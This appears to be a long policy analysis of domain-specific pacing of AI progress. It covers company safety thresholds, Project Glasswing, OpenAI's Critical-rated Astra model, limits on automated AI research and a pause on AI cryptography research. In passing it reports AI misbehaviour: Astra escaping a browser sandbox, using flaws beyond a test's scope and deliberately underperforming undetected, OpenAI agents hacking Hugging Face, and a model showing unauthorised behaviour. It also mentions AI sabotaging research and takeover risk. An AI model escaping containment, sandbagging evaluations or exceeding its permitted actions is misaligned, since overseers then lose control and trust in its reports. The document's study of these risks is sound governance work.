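For dangers that begin at a threshold, the ratio is the time AI would take to reach the threshold divided by the time defenders need. In the earlier example, hospitals needed two years, and AI growing at 20 points a year would cover the remaining 10 points in six months. The ratio is 6/24, or 0.25, which gives the same safe rate as before, 5 points a year.

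The regulator still has to make sure every domain slows down. If it calculated k and then checked only that average growth stayed at 4.2, a developer could comply by putting all 12.6 points of growth into cyberattack.

### Which domain binds

The binding domain need not be the one where AI improves fastest or could do the most harm. Suppose biology replaces mathematics in the example, with growth of 8 points a year and an adaptation rate of 4. Suppose also the country closes most of its retraining colleges and can now absorb only 1 point a year in office work. AI still improves fastest at cyberattack, and an engineered virus could still kill the most people. But the ratios are 0.3 for cyberattack, 0.5 for biology and 0.17 for office work. Office work binds because the country has almost stopped adapting there, even though AI improves more slowly in office work than in any other domain.

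The rule would then slow medical research to a sixth of its speed to protect bookkeepers. Most people would object, and nothing in the formula addresses their objection, because it doesn't include how bad each harm is. Severity can affect the pace only when somebody decides which domains belong on the list.

In the real world, biology is a good candidate for the binding domain. Fist and Khan note that AI can already design working viral genomes, while defences such as protective equipment may not be ready in time for an attack. If those defences are not improving at all, k is zero and the rule requires pausing all AI progress.

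### Domain thresholds in company frameworks

The leading developers each publish a safety framework, a voluntary policy that sets capability thresholds in several dangerous domains and describes what the company will do when a model crosses one. A company usually builds one model for everything, so missing safeguards in one domain can delay the model's use in all the others. If the safeguards for biology are ready in March, those for AI research in May and those for hacking in September, the model comes out in September.

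OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. A danger can be added only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Gradual job losses would probably not count as immediate or impossible to remedy, so office work could not be the domain that sets the pace for the rest.

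OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds in each domain, High and Critical. When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At Critical, it also needs them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. Read literally, this rule lets OpenAI resume development once it has decided what the safeguards should be, although other passages require the safeguards to reduce the risk sufficiently.

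*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

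Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, and AI R&D. If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model outside the company. Internal use and further development can continue before then, provided the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are secure enough. For AI R&D, high-risk internal use must also wait until the risk is acceptable.

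| Company | Before release | During development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Safeguards from High upwards | Halt at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Safeguards and published risk reports | No unconditional promise to halt |
| Google | Safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable | May continue if the weights are secure enough |

All three frameworks mainly define their thresholds by level of capability, but the thresholds for AI research include something close to a speed limit. OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a model that produces a new generation of AI in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's includes automated research doubling the pace of AI progress. If progress had been multiplying effective compute by 9 each year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81, because two years of growth would happen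 in one.

The minimum rule delays release until hospitals and software companies can absorb the new capability, whereas the frameworks let a developer release a model once its own safeguards are good enough, even if nobody outside has adapted. OpenAI also states in its framework that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. If safeguards work, the delay can therefore be short.

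A company can also hold back only its own models. If one developer slows its progress in hacking from 20 points a year to 6 and an equally strong rival continues at 20, the best available model still improves by 20 points a year. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and show that overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. Google can also take similar public models into account when it judges how much risk a release would add.

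### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The clearest case of a company holding back a whole model because of one domain is Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic decided not to make generally available because of its hacking ability. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before attackers had a model as capable of hacking.

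Epoch AI collected the participants' reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used Mythos Preview and other frontier models to do the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (simulated attacks on one's own systems) in under three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and the internet company Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. Amazon's cloud business found more to improve in some of its most heavily tested code.

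These reports show that defenders benefited from the head start, but not how many attacks the delay prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened after a general release. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If so, attackers had part of the ability despite the delay. But Mythos Preview's clearest advantage was in exploiting flaws, not in finding them. Epoch AI concluded that wide availability would probably force defenders to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. The delay was reasonable on that evidence.

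Everyone outside the programme also had to wait to use the model for science, translation or office work. The wait lasted about two months, until Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards. Anthropic had slowed access but kept developing its models, and by then it also had a successor, Claude Mythos 5, that was modestly better at hacking.

### OpenAI reaches its critical threshold

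On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had Critical hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) first reported this, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI rates a model Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. It had not rated any earlier model above High.

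OpenAI paused only the Astra activities that failed to meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a wider slowdown. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It moved safety research to the new, more secure environments first, while many other Astra workloads waited. Monitoring required additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

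By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer underneath. It had also found and used two unknown flaws during a test meant to involve only known ones. OpenAI had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and on 3 September it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the company's first Critical model. OpenAI released it to the public with safeguards and initially limited its advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

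Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads "halt". Senator Bernie Sanders quoted the promise in a letter asking the companies to pause all AI development. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the letter, welcomed OpenAI's precautions but observed that the company did not want an extended pause. OpenAI had announced its new security controls on the same day as the warning, so it could argue that it had already specified the safeguards. A reader could also have expected all development to stop until the safeguards were shown to work, which did not happen.

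The threshold was only one cause of the slowdown. OpenAI was also responding to the July incident, not involving Astra, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. The two-week pause was mostly a response to that incident, while the restrictions on Astra were mostly due to the threshold.

In either case, worry about hacking slowed training that would have improved the models at many other things. But the slowdown was small. At the usual rate of 14 index points a year, two weeks without progress means a loss of about half a point. A full year at 30% of that rate would mean a loss of 9.8 points.

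OpenAI has since held back a model for a reason that is not specific to any one domain. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. On the same day, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would slow general training directly, whichever domain the danger came from.

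### Does the worst harm outweigh the delay?

Slowing everything makes sense only if the harm it prevents in the binding domain is worse than the loss of progress in all the others. Slowing down is hardest to justify in medicine. Suppose a new treatment depends on two more years of AI progress and would save 10,000 lives a year. If k is 0.3, that progress takes six years and eight months, and the delay leads to about 47,000 deaths that the treatment would have prevented.

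A pandemic that killed 5 million people would be about a hundred times worse than the delay, so the delay would be justified if it lowered the chance of such a pandemic by about one percentage point. A cyberattack that killed 5,000 people would not justify the delay even if slowing AI were certain to prevent it, unless one also counted the economic damage. The argument for slowing everything is therefore much stronger for biology than for hacking, and the domain that sets the pace may be one where the argument is weak.

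Supporters of the rule can reply that these figures overstate the loss. Clinical trials take years whatever the pace of AI, so slower AI progress would lengthen only part of the path to a new treatment. Hospitals can also keep adopting existing models. Fist and Khan suggest that if the government limited automated AI research, companies could move staff and computing power into spreading AI through the economy and into specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Overall innovation might not slow at all if they did.

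That is a good defence of a limit on AI research, but a weaker one of the minimum rule, which would also slow improvements to AlphaFold. A regulator could exempt narrow medical tools, but would then have to judge which ones are harmless. A better defence of the rule is that some catastrophes are permanent, while a delayed treatment still arrives. Patients would die during the delay, however, so a regulator should reserve the rule for dangers on the scale of a pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

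### Defenders need the same models

Slowing AI also slows the defenders' own AI tools, which supplied 2 of the 6 points that they could absorb in the earlier example. Under the minimum rule their adaptation rate is then 4 + 2k, and the condition becomes

20k ≤ 4 + 2k.

The largest k that satisfies the condition is 4/18, or about 0.22 instead of 0.3, and average growth falls to 3.1 points a year. If all 6 points came from AI, the condition would be 20k ≤ 6k, which no positive k can meet, so slowing attack and defence together would never let the defenders catch up.

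Project Glasswing offers a way around this. If a company keeps developing its models but gives them to defenders first, the defenders keep the full benefit of AI and only the attackers have to wait. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes the same case and describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage before offensive abilities become widely available. According to Fist and Khan, a US government programme provides 30 days of early access. Verizon found that organisations take a median of 43 days to patch fully, so many would still be exposed when the early access ended.

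Early access works less well in biology, because a hospital with access to the model still has no vaccine. It also does not address dangers that arise inside the company developing the model. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI's test environment, so delaying a public release could not have stopped them. To reduce such dangers, a company has to slow development itself or contain it much better.

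### Finding the hazard in time

The rule also depends on someone identifying the most exposed domain before harm occurs. OpenAI had little notice with Astra. It issued its warning one day after reaching its conclusion, which was based on tests from the previous few days, and the model already existed. Google tries to get earlier notice by setting alert thresholds below the dangerous level, and it may test more often if rapid progress is shrinking the safety margin.

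OpenAI tightened security when it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical ability, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra did. Acting once a danger can't be ruled out is a sensible standard for severe dangers, but it depends on tests that models may learn to defeat. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform on a test without its monitors detecting it.

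Governments would also have to estimate society's adaptation rates, and few have the information to do so. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026) assessed how well 24 countries are prepared for frontier AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and such reports are among the most direct evidence of whether defences are keeping up.

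Uncertain estimates also tend to make the rule slow AI too much. Suppose three domains all have a true ratio of 0.5, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The estimates are right on average, but the smallest of the three is 0.4 seven times out of eight. The regulator will therefore set k at 0.425 on average, and closer to 0.4 with more domains. A regulator can correct for this, and erring towards caution may be acceptable when the danger is a pandemic. Without a correction, though, adding a domain to the list will on average slow AI further, even if that domain is no more exposed than the rest.

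Leaving a domain off the list can be worse. Companies disagree about which domains belong on it. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, while Google still has a threshold for harmful manipulation. Mathematics may belong on the list too, since Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 that unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

This objection is weaker against the minimum rule than against a set of separate limits, because slowing everything also delays dangers that nobody has listed. If AI would reach an unknown threshold in six months, a k of 0.3 postpones that to 20 months and gives people more time to notice. But this protection is accidental, since k depends only on the listed domains. If they permit a k of 0.9, the unknown danger arrives only three weeks later.

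### A veto for one domain

Whoever estimates the adaptation rate of the binding domain controls the pace of all AI. If a cybersecurity agency lowered its estimate from 6 points to 2, k would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, and research on medicines would slow by two-thirds along with everything else. The agency would have a reason to choose the lower figure, because the public would blame it for a successful attack but not for a treatment that arrived late. A software industry that neglected its repairs could also slow everyone else down.

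Companies avoid giving any one team that power. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends what to do when a model crosses a threshold, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Governments could copy this by having specialists publish their estimates and leaving the final decision to a body that is also responsible for the benefits of AI. An estimate could expire after six months unless the specialists justified it again. But if that body could ignore any estimate it disliked, commercial pressure might leave the most exposed domain without protection.

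The rule does at least show where to spend money. Raising the adaptation rate for cyberattack from 6 to 7 raises k to 0.35 and permits another 2.1 points of growth a year across the three domains combined, while raising the rate for mathematics permits no extra growth. A developer that wanted to go faster would therefore have a reason to pay for software repairs until cyber defenders could absorb 15 points a year, when mathematics would also start to limit the pace.

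### The cost of treating domains as inseparable

This analysis assumes that developers cannot slow the binding domain alone. If they could, growth could be 6 points a year in hacking, 12 in mathematics and 5 in office work. No domain would exceed its adaptation rate, and average growth would be 7.7 points a year instead of 4.2.

The premise is most plausible for automated AI research, because better research tools speed up progress in every domain. Anthropic says it focuses its tests of automated research on AI partly because rapid progress there could make all the other threats develop very quickly. If AI research is the hazard that sets the limit, slowing it would largely slow everything else anyway. For hacking or biology, losing the 3.5 points of average growth under the minimum rule is worthwhile only if separate limits would fail.

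## Setting a separate limit for each domain

Domain-specific pacing sets a separate limit for each hazardous domain, either on how fast AI capability may grow or on who may use it. In the invented example, a regulator would let AI improve each year by 6 points at cyberattack, 12 at mathematics and 5 at office work, the most that society can absorb in each domain.

| Domain | Growth without a limit | Adaptation rate | Every domain halved | Every domain slowed to 30% | Separate limits |
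| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattack | 20 | 6 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Office work | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Average | 14 | | 7 | 4.2 | 7.7 |

With a separate limit for each domain, AI improves by an average of 7.7 points a year. That is faster than if the regulator halved every rate, yet no domain improves faster than its adaptation rate. A domain without serious hazards needs no limit.

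These gains depend on separability, the degree to which developers can limit capability in one domain without limiting it in the others, but separability does not have to be perfect. Suppose each point of progress in mathematics spills over into s points in cyberattack. If mathematics grows by 12 points, cyberattack gains 12s points before anyone trains a model on hacking, so both limits can hold only if 12s ≤ 6, or s ≤ 1/2. If s is 1, the regulator has to hold mathematics to 6 points as well, and the average falls to 5.7, which is still better than the 4.2 from slowing every domain to 30%. The average falls all the way to 4.2 only if all three domains always grow in the same fixed proportion.

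### Where a limit can apply

A limit on hacking could apply to a company's research, the material it trains a model on, who gets the finished model, or what they may use it for.

| Point of application | Example for hacking | Slows capability itself | Slows its spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | No projects to discover new kinds of attack | Yes | Yes |
| Training | No hacking exercises in reinforcement learning | Yes, apart from spillover | Yes |
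| Access | Only approved security teams get the model | No | Yes |
| Use | The model refuses to attack other people's systems | No | Yes |

If a company trains an excellent hacking model and shares it only with a few trusted partners, anyone who steals the model still gets its full ability. A thief would get much less if the company had never trained the model to hack. Restricting access also stops working once another developer releases an equally good model without restrictions.

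A company can restrict access to a model, or how it is used, within a day and lift the restriction just as quickly. A company that leaves hacking out of training has to do more training if it changes its mind, and defenders lose a useful tool in the meantime. Access limits therefore suit dangers that come from outsiders when defenders can use the same model to prevent them.

AI R&D is an exception to the table. A rule against using the newest models for AI research slows the growth of capability, even though it restricts only how the models are used.

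### Differential technological development

The idea of slowing some technologies and not others predates modern AI. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a paper on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could still influence how fast and in what order technologies arrive. He called for "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

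Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) restated the principle with more emphasis on existential risk and applied it to the order in which whole technologies arrive. If superintelligent AI arrived before advanced nanotechnology, it might help people manage the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology arrived first, humanity would have to survive both technologies without such help.

Later writers changed the emphasis. In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues distinguished between safety technologies, which make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies, which reduce the harm it does, and substitutes, which provide the same benefit with less risk. They were concerned mainly with timing, so a dangerous technology might need to wait only until defences against it were ready. A year later Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency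 network Ethereum, argued for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. He mainly wanted to speed up defences, partly because he distrusted whoever would have the power to slow everything else.

Under this principle, a regulator can slow capability growth in a domain, raise the domain's adaptation rate, or do both. In the example, the regulator could protect hospitals by cutting cyberattack capability growth from 20 points to 6. If it also paid for enough software repairs to raise the adaptation rate to 10, it could allow growth of 10 points.

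Bostrom's examples are easier to sort into defensive and offensive than AI skills are. A government can fund a vaccine without funding a biological weapon because they are different products, but attackers and defenders use the same model skill to find software flaws. Training alone can't speed up defence and slow down attack for skills like this, so differential development has to work through access, by giving defenders the model first.

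### AI research as a domain

AI R&D is hard to limit separately because better research speeds up every other domain. If automation multiplies the pace of research by m, AI improves by m × gᵢ points a year in domain i. When m rises from 1 to 2, yearly growth in the example becomes 40 points in cyberattack, 32 in mathematics and 12 in office work. To keep the limits at 6, 12 and 5, the regulator would have to hold back 61 points of growth across the three domains instead of 19. Automation would also speed up some defences, but hospital staff would not install patches twice as fast.

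Holding m at 1 would not be enough either, because AI would still improve at cyberattack by 20 points a year, and society can absorb only 6. A limit on AI R&D makes the other limits easier to keep but cannot replace them.

The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, has published a proposal to limit AI R&D specifically. Under it, the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage a form of differential development within them, in which they moved computing power and staff out of that research. Some of these resources would go to diffusion, which means running existing models for customers and building new applications. The rest would go to making further automation safer, either by improving the models or by strengthening society's defences.

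The institute does not think automation justifies such a step yet. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, to write guidelines in advance. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs, which lines of research pose less risk, and how a company could move its resources elsewhere and stay in business. AI could still improve much faster than it does today. The institute mainly wants to avoid daily jumps as large as Claude Mythos.

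The institute gives no values for its thresholds and doesn't say whether they should cover all research above a certain speed or only research aimed at particular capabilities. A limit on the speed of all automated research would work much like single-rate pacing. A limit only on automated research into hacking or virology would be domain-specific, but a company could comply with it and still let AI design better general-purpose models, which might be better at hacking anyway.

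### Only models at least nine months old

One of the four options that AI Futures Project published in August would bar a company from using a model for AI R&D until some time, perhaps nine months, after the model finished training. It would set no thresholds on research. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the same kind of rule, but about a twentieth as long.

The nine-month rule becomes stricter as progress speeds up. At 14 index points a year, a nine-month-old model is 10.5 points behind the newest one. If that pace doubled, the gap would be 21 points. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research can therefore accept the rule because they would expect to give up little, and it would still strongly limit the runaway acceleration that others fear.

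AI Futures Project modelled the effects of the nine-month rule and compared them with those of its compute shares. The rule allowed faster progress while models were relatively weak and slower progress once they were strong. This favours the rule, since the group would rather gain time late than early. But the result comes from the group's forecasting model, which depends on guesses about how much AI speeds up research.

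The rule would also change who gets new models first. Fist and Khan observe that companies today appear to use their best models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Under the nine-month rule, customers could have a model long before its developer could use it for research, so society would have more time to respond. AI would also take longer to become able to sabotage AI research, for instance by making the next model loyal to itself instead of to people.

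Early public release of a model that is good at hacking would also help attackers, a drawback that AI Futures Project does not discuss at length. The rule would therefore have to come with separate limits on access. The rule would also have to cover everyone, or a start-up could buy access to the newest model and use it for the AI research that the model's own developer had to do with an older one.

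To enforce the rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI R&D. AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some practice. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to abuse.

### Measuring the acceleration at Anthropic

Anyone who limits AI R&D has to know how much AI is already speeding it up. The evidence conflicted when the Institute for Progress reviewed it in the summer. Anthropic's benchmarks suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration as of August.

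METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look so far by outsiders. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor closer to 1.3 or 3.

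The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies.

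METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest, so AI may have sped up messier work less.

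These estimates are too imprecise for a strict threshold. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research as a danger point, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values on both sides of it. METR also could not publish its full case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate reason, since publishing research methods could undermine the limit a regulator was trying to set, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check whether the limit is in the right place.

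In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published the review in November, nearly four months later. Kinniment and colleagues found that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve, so the measurement problem may get worse.

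### The cryptography pause

In late 2026 the US government began to restrict AI research in one small part of mathematics. Public-key encryption, which protects web browsing and private messages, relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers. Nobody has proved that these calculations must be hard to reverse, and in September Pimpale warned that AI might find a way to reverse them (*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, 2026).

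By then AI companies and the government had been discussing the danger privately since the summer. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The news alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications for the US government. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and some intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

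Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that all three companies paused. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google had nearly halted its cryptography research in November, and one of them said Anthropic had been waiting since October. VandeHei was less certain that every company had complied.

On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that tests of unreleased models had led each company, independently, to flaws in some of the encryption methods that keep internet traffic secure. These flaws are as old as the mathematics on which the methods rely. They do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and the companies see no immediate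 threat to the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the names of the affected algorithms, the companies' methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies had expected to take several years to move their own systems to the new standards, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

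The reported pause limits research, and the companies' other measures limit access and use, but none of them limits training. If the next models are better at mathematics in general, they will probably also be better at breaking codes, even if no one has asked them to do it. The pause therefore delays discoveries but may not slow the growth in models' ability to make them, so several could come close together when research resumes.

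Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering further measures: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, limits on what commercial users can do, and a requirement that it see any significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

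### Goldwasser's argument against slowing

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing this research but favours careful disclosure. Shafi Goldwasser won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for her work on cryptography. Her first reason is that attacks make cryptography stronger. People trust an encryption method because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, so if they stop trying, nobody learns which methods deserve that trust. Her second reason is that discoveries may not stay within one country or a few companies. If American researchers slow down, adversaries can still find the same weaknesses.

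EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) reports that Goldwasser wants organisations to prepare faster for the new standards and adopt defences they can change easily. Goldwasser does not conclude that today's encryption is failing. Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser's second reason with approval in their joint statement, although both had reportedly paused their own research.

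The first reason is strong when a discovery leads to a repair. In this case replacements already exist, and the discoveries helped persuade the government to call for a faster move to them. But until banks, hospitals and websites have moved, a spy could steal any new method of attack. This supports a short pause while organisations replace the most important systems, but not a permanent one. Secrecy also has a drawback, because an organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are weak cannot replace those first.

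The strength of the second reason depends on how far ahead American companies are. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If the lead in code-breaking is similar, the pause has already used up about two-thirds of it. AI Futures Project estimates a general lead of four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. On that view, a pause in research could slow Chinese work too, because there would be less to copy or steal.

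Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign companies could do the research freely, adding that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". This is probably right over several years but less obvious over six months, which is about how long Anthropic and OpenAI have allowed for moving their own systems.

### Who draws the boundaries

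A regulator that limits code-breaking research has to separate it from ordinary mathematics. Anthropic recently published papers on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians study lattices for their own sake, but several post-quantum encryption methods also rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. A theorem about lattices might be useless to a code-breaker or might weaken the encryption standards that the NSA wants everyone to adopt, and it can be hard to tell which before someone proves it.

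The people best able to draw such a boundary often have an interest in where it goes. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the expertise and staff to test the best models for this danger. But the NSA also breaks codes, so if it sees new weaknesses first, it may be tempted to keep some for spying instead of having them repaired. Its public warning in December, which came sooner than even the companies expected, suggests that it does not always choose secrecy. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The government has not explained its reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether those decisions were right.

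Restrictions by domain can also exclude people from their own work. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' research, leaving them unable to read it. AI companies employ such experts worldwide and would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans.

### Relabelling the work

Developers could evade a separate limit by describing their work differently. They could present research on attacks as security testing, or code-breaking as number theory. Sometimes the description would be accurate. A company that asks a model to break into its own software is doing security testing, but it also learns how to build a better attacker.

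For safety research, AI Futures Project would remove the incentive to relabel by making companies publish their work. In most hazardous domains, publication would be dangerous. A company that published its code-breaking results to prove it was following the rules would give them to every attacker, and the same is true of research on dangerous viruses. Regulators would need methods that take more judgement than counting chips. They would have to rely either on inspectors with access to confidential work or on AI Futures Project's alternative, in which auditors estimate how much the research would benefit a company's capabilities and adjust its allowance accordingly.

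### How many regulators and measurements

The Institute for Progress proposes dividing the work among existing agencies. CAISI would test models and advise the other agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention would manage biological risks, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would manage hacking risks, and the Treasury would manage financial risks. The institute wants CAISI to have at least 184 staff and $84 million a year for its present tasks, and expects a coordinated response to automated research to require considerably more.

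Regulators need to estimate capability growth and the adaptation rate in each hazardous domain, which makes 2n estimates for n domains. A regulator that slows everything at a single rate to protect the most exposed domain needs the same 2n estimates to identify that domain. Separate limits add work mainly in enforcement, because inspectors have to check every domain instead of taking one measurement to confirm that everything has slowed by the same factor.

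Separate limits confine mistakes to one domain. If a cybersecurity agency is too cautious and lowers its limit from 6 points to 2, AI progress slows down in hacking but not in medical research. The agency no longer has a veto over all of AI, and people who want faster progress in medicine have no reason to put pressure on it.

The disadvantage of separate limits is that more estimation errors are dangerous. Suppose again that safe growth in each of three domains is half the present rate, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6 of the present rate. A regulator that applies the lowest estimate to every domain allows too much growth only if all three estimates are too high, which happens one time in eight. With separate limits, at least one domain grows too fast seven times in eight. Regulators can correct for this by setting each limit somewhat below their estimate, but that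 gives up some of the extra speed that separate limits allow.

Separate limits also don't protect against a danger that nobody has listed. In the example, a regulator that saw mathematics as harmless would have let it advance at 16 points a year without a limit, and might have first learned about the weaknesses in encryption from an attack.

### Whether rivals would agree

Governments and companies already find it hard to agree on one limit. Separate limits would require them to agree on what each domain includes, how to measure progress in it and how fast that progress may be. Every limit would favour some parties over others. A company that sells coding tools would resist a strict limit on hacking if it also restricted programming, and a country that was behind in one domain would want a loose limit there.

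Verification would also be harder. An inspector can count chips without knowing what they compute, but verifying a limit on hacking requires seeing what a model learns. AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on outside auditors than the US government would have choosing them for its own companies. In code-breaking, it seems unlikely that either country would let the other's inspectors in. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has such a strong interest in it. The companies' willingness to pause in that domain may therefore be weak evidence of how they would respond to limits in others.

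Negotiators could keep a single number by limiting risk instead of capability. Unlike a limit on average capability, a limit on total risk also constrains every domain. Risks cannot be negative, so if a company's total risk must stay below 1%, the risk from each domain must too. AI Futures Project, for example, would have outside assessors hold each frontier company to roughly a 1% chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. Three companies at that level for 18 months would together have about a 42% chance of causing one, which the group admits is enormously high. It thinks the United States might not be able to get the risk much lower on its own without falling behind China. Companies would also pressure the assessors to report low numbers.

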